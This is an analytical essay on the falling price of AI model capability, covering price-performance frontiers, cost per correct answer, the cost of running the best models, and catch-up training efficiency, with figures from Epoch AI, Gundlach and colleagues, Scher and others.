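Either way, the price in the example fell much faster than average. A factor of 13 a year gives a fall of about 46-fold in 18 months, while the example's rate is more than 80-fold a year. The example starts when the score was new and expensive and ends just after an unusually large price cut, so the fall is real but a poor guide to what a typical customer should expect.

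### A regression on many models

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, for dates from April 2024 to November 2025, by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. They took the prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, always using the cheapest provider.

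They then fitted one equation to each benchmark, instead of a separate line to each score:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t* + error

The second term accounts for the higher cost of better models. The third term gives the change in cost over time for models with the same score, so the yearly factor is *e* to the power −β₂. Gundlach and colleagues use the logit of the score because raw scores can't rise above 100%.

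Their main results include only models on the price-performance frontier. They drop a model if an earlier one scored better on the benchmark at a lower cost, since a customer who cared only about that benchmark would have no reason to buy the later one.

| Benchmark | Yearly factor, frontier models (90% interval) | Yearly factor, all models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 3.8 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 7.0 |
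| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | 1.6 |

Prices fall more slowly without the filter. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to developers designing many models for speed or for other kinds of work. The filter also creates some of the measured fall, because it keeps a later model only if it improves on earlier ones in score or cost.

This study's results are closer to Epoch's than the headline figures are, because the intervals are wide. The interval for AIME comfortably includes a factor of 13, and both studies found that prices fell fastest in mathematics. The estimate for software engineering is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes a factor of 1, which would mean no fall in price. This is a serious gap in the evidence, since software is one of the main things customers buy these models for.

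Prices also fall faster at some levels of performance than at others, which a single equation doesn't account for. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their score on GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest group and only 1.7 in the lowest, equivalent to halving about every two and a half months and every 16 months. The pattern fits Roodman and Bye's finding about age, because models reached the highest scores most recently.

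Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, so customers' bills are not necessarily falling. However, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that a capability that is expensive to use when it first appears may soon be cheap.

### Algorithms, hardware and competition

A price can fall because running the model takes fewer operations, because chips perform each operation more cheaply, or because the seller accepts a smaller margin. Gundlach and colleagues separate the effect of margins from the other two causes by looking at open-weight models. Competition between hosts should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them, so the researchers attribute any fall in price to better technology.

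Hardware costs for a fixed level of performance have dropped by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing the rate at which open-weight prices fall by this factor gives the contribution of algorithms, and dividing the rate for all frontier models by the open-weight rate gives the contribution of competition.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
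| Open-weight frontier models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The factor for algorithms is about 3 on both benchmarks, the largest of the three. It includes better training data, distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one) and designs that use only part of the model for each token. Because it is whatever is left after the division, it also includes any other cause that the calculation misses. It applies to the cost of inference, not training.

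The figure for competition is much less certain. Competition accounts for about 9% of the fall in price (measured in logarithms) on GPQA Diamond and 37% on AIME. The intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap almost completely on GPQA Diamond, so the data there are consistent with competition having no effect. Some other evidence does suggest an effect. Gundlach and colleagues saw a sudden drop in the prices of closed models with mid-range scores, but no similar drop among open-weight models. An earlier post, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, found that the prices of open-licence models fell more slowly and more evenly than prices in general, and suggested that cheap open models had forced down the prices of the closed models that followed.

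Competition can lower prices by cutting sellers' margins only until the price reaches the cost of running the model, whereas chips and algorithms can keep improving. If competition caused much of the fall in prices on AIME, those prices should fall more slowly once margins are thin.

The causes of a particular price cut, such as Luna's, are hard to separate. OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient serving, and its *How GPT-5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes optimisations to its models and the systems that run them. Axios also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. If the margin stayed the same, an 80% cut within three weeks of launch would require a very large gain in efficiency, but only OpenAI knows what Luna costs to run.

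Prices may even be below cost. Replying to Roodman and Bye, the reader Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall came from investors subsidizing customers' usage, and guessed that the decline would be much slower if developers' losses were included. Subsidies could explain some of the fall in closed models' prices. They are a less convincing explanation for open-weight models, because many independent companies host these and few could afford to sell at a loss for long. Prices for open-weight models still fell by a factor of more than 4 a year.

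### Why the early estimates ranged from 9 to 900

In March 2025, Epoch AI reported that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The upper figure, which people still quote, is for matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond. It is based on only four models, released within seven months: GPT-4o at $7.50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6.00, Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 and Phi 4 at $0.12. The price fell about 63-fold in those seven months, which Epoch converted into an annual rate. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. The factor of 9 is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

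Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower estimates. They priced whole benchmark runs, so longer answers made a model more expensive. Their data start in April 2024 and leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, so a single cheap release affected the result less.

The later estimates also look narrower because they are averages, whereas Epoch's early range ran from the slowest single threshold to the fastest. The equivalent range in Gundlach and colleagues' results is 1.7 to 31, and Roodman and Bye's figures run from 4.7 to 75. The spread has shrunk a good deal, but how fast the price falls still depends heavily on which level of capability a customer needs.

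### A much slower fall across the whole market

Zhu found that the price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year, a factor of only 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). This estimate covers all the text and code models on sale, not just the cheapest. Zhu related each model's list price per token to its capability and to the month, then estimated the monthly change in price with capability held fixed.

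Nearly all of the fall came from new models. Sellers cut the prices of models already on sale by only about 7% a year, so a customer who stays with one model gets very little of the saving that these studies describe. Half of the total fall happened in two months, February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

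Part of the difference from Epoch's factor of 13 comes from averaging over models that few people buy. Zhu had usage data for 56 models in 2025. Among these, the price fell by a factor of about 7 a year with all models weighted equally, and by about 22 with models weighted by the tokens customers used. The intervals are wide and the usage data comes from one marketplace, OpenRouter, but customers there clearly moved towards models that offered more for the money.

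Tracking only the cheapest model does not close the gap. Among models above the typical capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by a factor of just 1.6 a year. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the number of tokens used. A strong new model can reach an old score with very little reasoning, as Luna seems to do with a few hundred tokens per question, and the price per token doesn't reflect that saving.

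Zhu tried to test this with prices per completed task, but could not tell a rise from a fall in the data. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply that count to every earlier month. The series also included only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest at some level in Epoch's data. It therefore neither supports nor contradicts a factor of 13.

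### Whether cheap models are as good as their scores

All these studies treat two models with the same score as equally good. The cheapest model at a given score is usually a small one, and small models may do better on benchmarks than in real work. Developers can train a small model intensively on material that resembles the benchmark questions, while the large model that first reached the score may have broader knowledge that the benchmark doesn't test. If so, the customer is paying less for a less capable model.

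Including one small model, Microsoft's Phi 4, can make prices appear to fall several times faster. Phi 4 is the last and cheapest model in nine of the 21 price series in Epoch's 2025 data, all of them based on exams in science, mathematics or programming. It appears in none of the four series based on users' votes on Arena. The next cheapest models to match GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond are DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Refitting the line with those two in place of Phi 4 reduces the estimated yearly fall in price from a factor of about 900 to about 150. Epoch's own line for models that match GPT-4o's Arena rating gives a factor of about 180.

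The effect on Epoch's later estimate is probably smaller. Ihle and colleagues found that open-weight models were about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones. Suppose that cheap models generally reach a public score four months before they reach the same level of real ability. At a factor of 13 a year, prices fall by a factor of about 2.4 in four months, so the true price of the capability would be 2.4 times the measured one. If a price series starts with a large model and ends two years later with a small one, the price would fall 72-fold instead of 169-fold, or by a factor of 8.5 a year instead of 13. This correction is substantial, but the result is still within the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

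Usage data from OpenRouter count against the strongest version of the objection, that small models are good only at benchmarks. If that were true, customers would try them and go back to larger ones. But the fall in price is steeper when weighted by usage, so many customers evidently found the cheaper models good enough for their tasks.

The larger uncertainty is about long, open-ended work, which none of Epoch's five benchmarks covers. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary pointed out that such work also involves failed attempts, checking and human approval, and expected its total cost to fall much more slowly. If a task needs $1 of model use and $1 of a person's time, and only the model's price falls, a 13-fold drop in a year would bring the total to $1.08, a saving of 46%. Another 13-fold drop the next year would save only 7 cents more.

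## Comparing rivals on quality and cost together

### The price-performance frontier

All customers benefit from falling prices, but they still have to choose among today's models. The choice between a better model and a cheaper one depends on the work, but there is no reason to buy a model that is both worse and more expensive than another. Gundlach and colleagues call a model dominated if another scores at least as high and costs no more, and either scores higher or costs less. The models that aren't dominated make up the price-performance frontier.

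Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December 2026 shows how a new model removes a rival from the frontier. Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). The table shows list prices and the scores that Amazon (2026) published for four models on three tests. AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon are internal Amazon tests, the first made up of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, and DeepSWE is a public coding benchmark.

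| Model | Input / output price | AI SWE | Ultra Long Horizon | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 78.7% | 72.6% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 85.3% | 60.1% | 71.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | 58.6% | 13.1% | 77.9% |
| Ergo | $1 / $3 | 65.4% | 20.5% | 74.2% |

Before Ergo, Kimi was the cheapest of these models and was on the frontier for AI SWE. Ergo scores higher at a lower price, so Kimi drops out. Opus also scores higher than Fable at a lower price, which leaves only Ergo and Opus. On Ultra Long Horizon, Fable is back on the frontier because it has the highest score. On DeepSWE, the frontier consists of only Ergo and Kimi. Of these three tests, Ergo beats Kimi only on the two that Amazon built. Public questions may inflate Kimi's score, or Amazon may have trained Ergo for the kind of work in its own tests.

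A dominated model can get back onto the frontier. Kimi cost an average of $1.58 per task on AI SWE and Ergo cost $1.41, so Moonshot would have to cut its prices by about 11% to undercut Ergo there. Moonshot could also compete on speed. Willison notes that it sells a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that is two to three times as fast at twice the price. The standard version dominates the fast one when only score and price are compared, but a customer waiting for an answer may still prefer the fast one.

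A new model often replaces a rival for only some customers. In July 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, the flagship it had released eleven weeks earlier. Kaliaperumal found that Luna beat GPT-5.5 on only 9 of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both, but on 7 of the 10 that covered agent and professional work. On a test of recall from long documents, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. A company searching through long contracts therefore had good reason to stay with GPT-5.5, while a company automating office work had little.

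A model can also be outcompeted by another from the same developer. Kaliaperumal plotted 15 combinations of model and effort setting from the GPT-5.6 family and found six of them off the frontier, including every setting of Terra, the mid-priced model. For each Terra setting, either Luna or Sol offered a better score for the same money or the same score for less. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Opus 5, at $5 and $25, matched or beat the more expensive Fable 5 on most benchmarks. On the coding test CursorBench, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable's best result at half the cost per task. Fable's slightly higher score technically keeps it on the frontier for that test, but few customers would pay double for so small a gain.

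In November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the cheap and middle parts of the frontier on GPQA Diamond, and closed models held most of the top. Cheap models suit high-volume jobs. CatalystNeuro, a software consultancy, wanted a model to read about ten thousand scientific papers and judge whether each had reused data from a shared archive. In August 2026, one pass cost a little over $100, or about a cent per paper. A model that cost ten cents more per paper would have added about $1,000.

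### The cost of a correct answer

The frontier tells customers which models to avoid but doesn't choose between the ones that remain. For that, they need to know what a correct answer costs. Token counts and prices give the cost of one attempt, but some attempts fail. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore divide the expected cost of an attempt, *C*, by the probability that it succeeds, *R*:

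cost of a correct answer = *C* / *R*

The cost per correct answer is what a customer pays on average when retrying until the answer is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *R*, the customer makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − *R*, has to start again. The average number of attempts, *n*, therefore satisfies *n* = 1 + (1 − *R*)*n*, which gives *n* = 1/*R*. A $2 attempt that succeeds half the time costs $4 per correct answer. If a model never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

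Erol and colleagues also include human experts among the options, priced at roughly what it costs to hire one. Their "frontier cost-of-pass" is the lowest cost of a correct answer across all the models and experts. By this standard, even the best model on sale isn't worth using for a task that a person does more cheaply.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and leaves out the cost of recognising a correct answer. In an experiment by Kaliaperumal, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, solved 58 of 100 school mathematics problems in a single attempt. If it had a 58% chance on every problem at every attempt, four attempts should produce at least one right answer on 97 problems. They did so on only 79, because the model kept failing on the same problems. Someone without an answer key would also have to pick one of the four answers. Picking the most common one gave 62 correct answers,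 a gain over 58 that could easily be chance.

A model that passes 65% of a benchmark's tasks may have a 65% chance of solving each one, or it may always solve the same 65% and never the rest. Its score is the same either way, but retrying helps only in the first case.

### When the more expensive model is the better buy

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said that Ergo completed its coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5 and about 3.5 times as fast, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The cost is the average per task, $1.41 for Ergo and therefore about $14.10 for Opus. It reflects both token use and token prices, but it isn't adjusted for the share of tasks each model passed, which was 65.4% for Ergo and 85.3% for Opus.

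Dividing by the pass rates gives $2.16 per correct answer for Ergo and $16.53 for Opus, so the gap narrows from 10-fold to 7.7-fold. This is the right comparison if software can check each answer at almost no cost, for example by running tests. If a person has to check each answer, every attempt costs *C* plus the price of the check. For this reason, The Rundown AI advises customers to include both retries and human review.

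| Cost of checking one answer | Ergo, per correct answer | Opus 5.5, per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.16 | $16.53 |
| $20 | $32.74 | $39.98 |
| $40 | $63.32 | $63.42 |
| $60 | $93.90 | $86.87 |

Opus is cheaper once a check costs more than about $40, because it needs fewer attempts and therefore fewer checks. The real threshold is probably lower, since Ergo is likely to fail repeatedly on some tasks.

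Other customers get only one attempt and suffer a loss if it fails. Let *c* be the price of an attempt with Opus and *L* the loss from a failure. With rounded pass rates, the expected costs are:

Ergo: 0.1*c* + 0.35*L*

Opus 5.5: *c* + 0.15*L*

Opus costs 0.9*c* more to run and saves 0.20*L* in failure costs, so it is cheaper overall when *L* is more than 4.5 times *c*, or about $63. A bug that takes an engineer an hour to find and repair could easily cost that much, while a failed draft that nobody uses costs much less.

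The threshold is lower for harder work, where the two models' success rates are further apart. On Ultra Long Horizon, Opus passes 60.1% of tasks and Ergo 20.5%. If Opus also cost ten times as much as Ergo there, it would be worth its price once a failure cost 2.3 times as much as an Opus attempt.

A customer with a cheap and reliable check can also use both models, sending each task to Ergo and passing only the failures to Opus. On AI SWE, this would cost about $1.41 + 0.346 × $14.10 = $6.29 per task, less than half the cost of using Opus for everything, and would solve at least as many tasks. The actual cost is probably somewhat higher, because the tasks Ergo fails may cost more than average to run on Opus.

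This comparison relies on Amazon's measurements of its own product. Peter DeSantis, who runs AI at AWS, conceded that Ergo was "not quite as good as the latest generation of closed-weight models", according to Gillin. Opus has several effort settings, and a lower one would reduce its cost and probably its pass rate, so a customer choosing between the two models should test Opus at more than one setting.

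### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini

CAISI also compared costs when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. Across seven tests, the model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and it was cheaper on five. It scored at least as high on all seven, so it dominated GPT-5.4 mini on the five where it was cheaper.

The two models' prices help explain why the result varied so much. Developers charge less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed in the same job.

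| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Suppose both models use the same number of tokens. A question about a 20,000-token document with a 1,000-token answer costs 3.8 cents on DeepSeek's model and 2.0 cents on OpenAI's. An agent on a long job rereads its earlier work at every step, so most of its input is cached. With 100,000 new input tokens, 2 million cached tokens and 50,000 output tokens, the job costs 38 cents on DeepSeek's model and 45 cents on OpenAI's. In practice the models use different numbers of tokens, which can widen or reverse these cost differences.

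CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that neither did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor cost significantly more per token. The choice fits CAISI's own capability estimates, which are 749 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

CAISI's comparison is still open to objection, because a customer considering DeepSeek's model may be using a far more expensive one and would then save much more by switching than CAISI's figures suggest. GPT-5.5, released in the same month, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, making its output price almost nine times that of DeepSeek's model. On three school mathematics contests, DeepSeek's model averaged 96% and GPT-5.5 scored close to 100%, so many customers could reasonably choose either for similar work. But on PortBench, which tests rewriting programs, GPT-5.5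 solved 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. For that kind of work, comparing their prices would overstate the saving from using DeepSeek's model unless the comparison included the cost of failures.

Excluding models by price per token is also a weakness because a model with expensive tokens can still be cheap per task if it uses few of them, so CAISI may have excluded an American model that would have beaten both.

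CAISI's method also counts costs only on tasks that both models solved. This avoids rewarding a model for giving up quickly, but it leaves out what customers pay for failed attempts. The omission probably has little effect here, since the two models' scores differed by at most seven percentage points on the seven tests, but it would matter a great deal when comparing Ergo and Opus.

### List prices and measured costs across model families

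The main families look closely matched on list price at the end of 2026. Fable 5.2 costs the same as GPT-6.2 Astra, and Sonnet 5.5 costs the same as GPT-6.2 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Measured costs are much further apart. SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task determines a model's real price. It noted in spring 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus but made up for much of the difference by using fewer tokens. The table compares the ratio of list prices with the ratio of measured costs for models from several families. A figure of 2 means the first model costs twice as much as the second.

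| Models compared | Ratio of list prices (input / output) | Work | Ratio of measured costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and Ergo | 4 / 6.7 | AI SWE | 10 |
| Opus 5.5 and Ergo | 4 / 6.7 | One podcast transcript | 3–5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo | 2 / 3.3 | AI SWE | 1.1 |
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 / 1 | Agents' Last Exam | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 | 0.2 overall | Zou's 12 kinds of task | 1.4 |

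On AI SWE, Opus must have used roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens as Ergo to cost ten times as much. Kimi must have used about a third to a half as many as Ergo, which nearly cancelled out its higher prices. These estimates ignore caching and assume that Amazon used list prices.

In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Bien had both models turn the same podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary, using an agent with four subagents and 25 tools. This time Ergo wrote 23% more output than Opus. The job cost $1.04 on Opus and between $0.21 and $0.35 on Ergo, depending on how much text Ergo had stored in the cache, which its logs didn't record. Half of the Opus bill was for storing text in the cache at $5 per million tokens, a charge separate from the usual list prices for input and output.

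Opus found 32 verified links and Ergo found 20, so Opus's cost per verified link was only about two to three times Ergo's. Bien thought Opus's better work was worth the extra money for this job, but still planned to publish the next episodes with Ergo. This was a single run, and another transcript could have given a different ratio.

The biggest ratios in the table come from Amazon and OpenAI, and each favours the company that reported it. Bien and Zou had no model of their own to promote, but their results also differ greatly from the list prices, and Zou's comparison reversed the order. Among Google's current models, Gemini 4 Neon is slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon and cheaper per task, so Carbon is no longer on the frontier on that measure.

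### Why the best model gets more expensive to run

Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark, while reaching a fixed score became several times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues explain that both can happen because the last gains in quality take a disproportionate amount of computing. In their example, the price of inference falls 10-fold, but improving the score by one percentage point takes 100 times as much inference, so running the best model costs 10 times as much as before. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI.

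The two trends together have a larger effect than either alone. Suppose this year's best model is also the most expensive on the market, at $1 per task. A year later, the new best model costs $5 per task, and the price of matching the old one has fallen 8-fold to 12.5 cents. The newest capability then costs 40 times as much as the one it replaced.

To find out how much of the progress came from higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose with and without holding the cost of the benchmark constant. They used models that were on the price-performance frontier when they came out. Their results translate into yearly growth in the odds of a correct answer:

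| Benchmark | Yearly growth in odds | With cost held constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.7-fold | 2.0-fold |
| AIME | 13-fold | 9-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.0-fold | 2.4-fold |

On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the improvement (measured in logarithms) was associated with higher spending. The share was much smaller in mathematics and software. On AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run could do about as well as one from three months earlier that cost $1.

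These estimates are less reliable than the size of the main dataset suggests. The figure of 3 to 18 comes from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Holding cost constant made no difference to the rate of improvement among the seven models for GPQA Diamond. The software estimates come from only 13 data points.

The rise may also have slowed since November 2025. Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus in the spring of 2026, but Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, now costs only twice as much as Opus 5.5. Anthropic also priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below Fable 5.1. But list prices alone are not enough to tell whether the rise has slowed, because a new model may use more tokens than the one before it.

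### Whether the burden lasts

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the high cost of running the best models will last. In February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain replied for Epoch AI that it may be temporary. Their disagreement starts with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. In Denain's summary, Ord holds that this training works mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Customers pay for those outputs every time they use the model, whereas the developer pays for training only once.

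Ord also argued that reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns, based on a chart of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. The score rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times as much inference, but only from about 33% to about 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Because the line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, matching the gain from inference would take two 100-fold increases in training, or 10,000 times as much computing.

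Denain accepted much of this. Harder tasks often need more steps, and training can't remove them entirely. But Ord had looked at the cost of models that were the best available at release, which leaves out how much cheaper the same capability becomes afterwards. That cost falls as smaller models learn to match larger ones, models learn to reason in fewer words, and software and chips become more efficient.

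Denain's example was a score of about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach it at high effort. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about 3-fold. At that rate, the cost would fall about 5-fold in a full year, the lower end of Denain's rough estimate of 5- to 10-fold.

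On the returns to reinforcement learning, Denain argued that the chart contained too little information to support a figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, and the slopes came from only a few points. Better algorithms could also make the training line steeper. In one study, a newer method improved scores more than twice as fast as a common older one, though with far less computing than OpenAI used. Gundlach and colleagues also question Ord's view, suggesting that reinforcement learning may explain why performance in mathematics and software improved with relatively little extra spending on inference, since such training doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

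Denain also gave reasons why the fall in cost might slow down or look faster than it is. Below some size, a model may be too small to work well as a general agent, however it is trained. Heavily distilled models, which learned from a larger model's outputs, seem more brittle and do better on benchmarks than in other work. Epoch's later estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall in price supports Denain's view of the pace, but it also comes from benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether the cheaper models do as well in other work.

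To show what the fall would mean, Denain imagined that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model charges $50,000 to do it. If costs fall 10-fold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower rate of 5-fold a year, it costs $2,000 after two years. If a human team would charge $20,000, the AI is more expensive than the team at launch but cheaper within a year at either rate.

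Denain's argument is strong for a customer with that one job. It doesn't apply to a customer who always needs the newest capability, because by the time the first job costs $500, the best model can do something harder at a new high price. That customer always bears the burden Ord describes, even though no single capability stays expensive for long.

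## Why matching a model takes less computing than building it first

The computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls over time, as does the cost of running one, so developers who reach that level later need less computing than the first did. Estimates of the reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. It helps determine how small a budget a company can have and still stay within months of the leader.

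### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up efficiency is the yearly factor, *r*, by which the training computation needed to match an existing capability falls. If the first model with that capability took *C*₀ arithmetic operations to train, a developer that matches it *t* years later needs

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ

Suppose the first model took 10²⁶ operations. Six months later, a follower needs 5.8 × 10²⁵ if *r* is 3, 2.5 × 10²⁵ if it is 16, and 1.3 × 10²⁵ if it is 60.

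Progress at the frontier, as distinct from catch-up efficiency, is how much better algorithms and data improve the leading models, apart from any growth in computing. Analysts can measure catch-up efficiency fairly directly from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training computation. To measure progress at the frontier, they have to estimate what a developer would have achieved by using far more computing with older methods, which usually nobody tried.

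Either of the two rates could be higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Aaron Scher gives reasons catching up may be faster. A follower knows the goal is reachable and can train on text written by the leader's model. Neither advantage helps anyone go beyond the best existing model. On the other hand, if extra computing brings ever smaller gains at the frontier, better algorithms may be worth more to the leader than to anyone else.

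Followers need the saving because they have much less computing. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The table shows how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget needs to match the leader's model. In the last column, the follower's budget grows 5-fold a year, as training computation for frontier models has since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

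| Yearly factor *r* | Time to match with a fixed budget | Time to match with a growing budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 10 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 5 months |

If the leader's budget also grows 5-fold a year, the follower stays 5 to 10 months behind indefinitely, because the leader benefits from better methods too. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gap in computing remains tenfold if both sides gain equally from the same method.

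The lags measured for open-weight and Chinese models are mostly four to eight months, which overlaps with this range. These lags aren't enough to determine *r*, because the gap in training computation is also uncertain. A follower with a third of the leader's computation would be about five months behind even if *r* were only 3.

### Where the estimates come from

The factor of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since made large gains in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The estimate is imprecise even for its own period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 according to Epoch AI's *The least understood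 driver of AI progress*, which uses updated data.

Other figures seem to support it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months, including a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But one of the three, the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues found, is for inference, not training.

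Ho and colleagues made a newer estimate with the capability scores behind the ECI. They assumed that

capability = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is the gain from using more of them, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving was *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6-fold.

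That result depends heavily on *k*. The three generations give savings of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold when used separately, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion in small training runs as in large ones. In one paper, Anson Ho instead treated progress as depending only on the date, as if every developer had equally good methods at any one time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill objects that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true rate of progress might be up to nine times slower.

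Scher used a simpler method for models from 2023 to 2025, combining Epoch's estimates of training computation with scores on the Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index, he kept the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less computation than any before it. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of their training computation. The table shows six of his twelve thresholds.

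| Score to reach | Models on the line | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | 17 |
| 35 | 5 | 26 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 |

The median factor across all twelve thresholds is 16. Scher also averaged the logarithms, giving more weight to the thresholds he trusted more, and got 57, which is rounded to "60×" in the title.

### Objections to the higher figures

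The factor of 30,000 shows how much a single model can matter. xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of computing, was the first model in the data to reach 45 points. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with far less. Anthropic can't have found a way to save that much computing in a week, but the method counts the difference as progress. Leaving out this threshold reduces the weighted average from 57 to about 25.

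Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the newer estimate by Ho and colleagues, raised this problem in a public discussion with Scher. Shah first argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the results. Scher recalculated without them and got a weighted average of 44 and the same median of 16. Shah accepted that his original claim was wrong, but still thought that removing two models had changed the average a lot. He would prefer two rates, one for catching up with developers that used a lot of computing to make up for weaker methods, and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

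The data also leave out many closed models, because their developers rarely publish how much computing they used. Scher thinks OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may well have needed less computing than Grok 3. With o1 included, the line would start lower and fall less steeply. Shah expects that missing models usually make the measured rate too low instead, so it is unclear whether the overall estimate is too high or too low.

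But training for benchmarks has become more common, which probably makes the rate look too high. Shah and Scher both acknowledge this limitation.

Newer models also need less computing to train partly because they use more of it when they answer. In Scher's check of his own results, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, which the company had released about seven and a half months earlier.

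| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 72 billion | 3 billion |
| Training operations | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²³ |
| Tokens written on the index's tests | 8.5 million | About 60 million |
| Cost of that output | $3.40 | About $38 |

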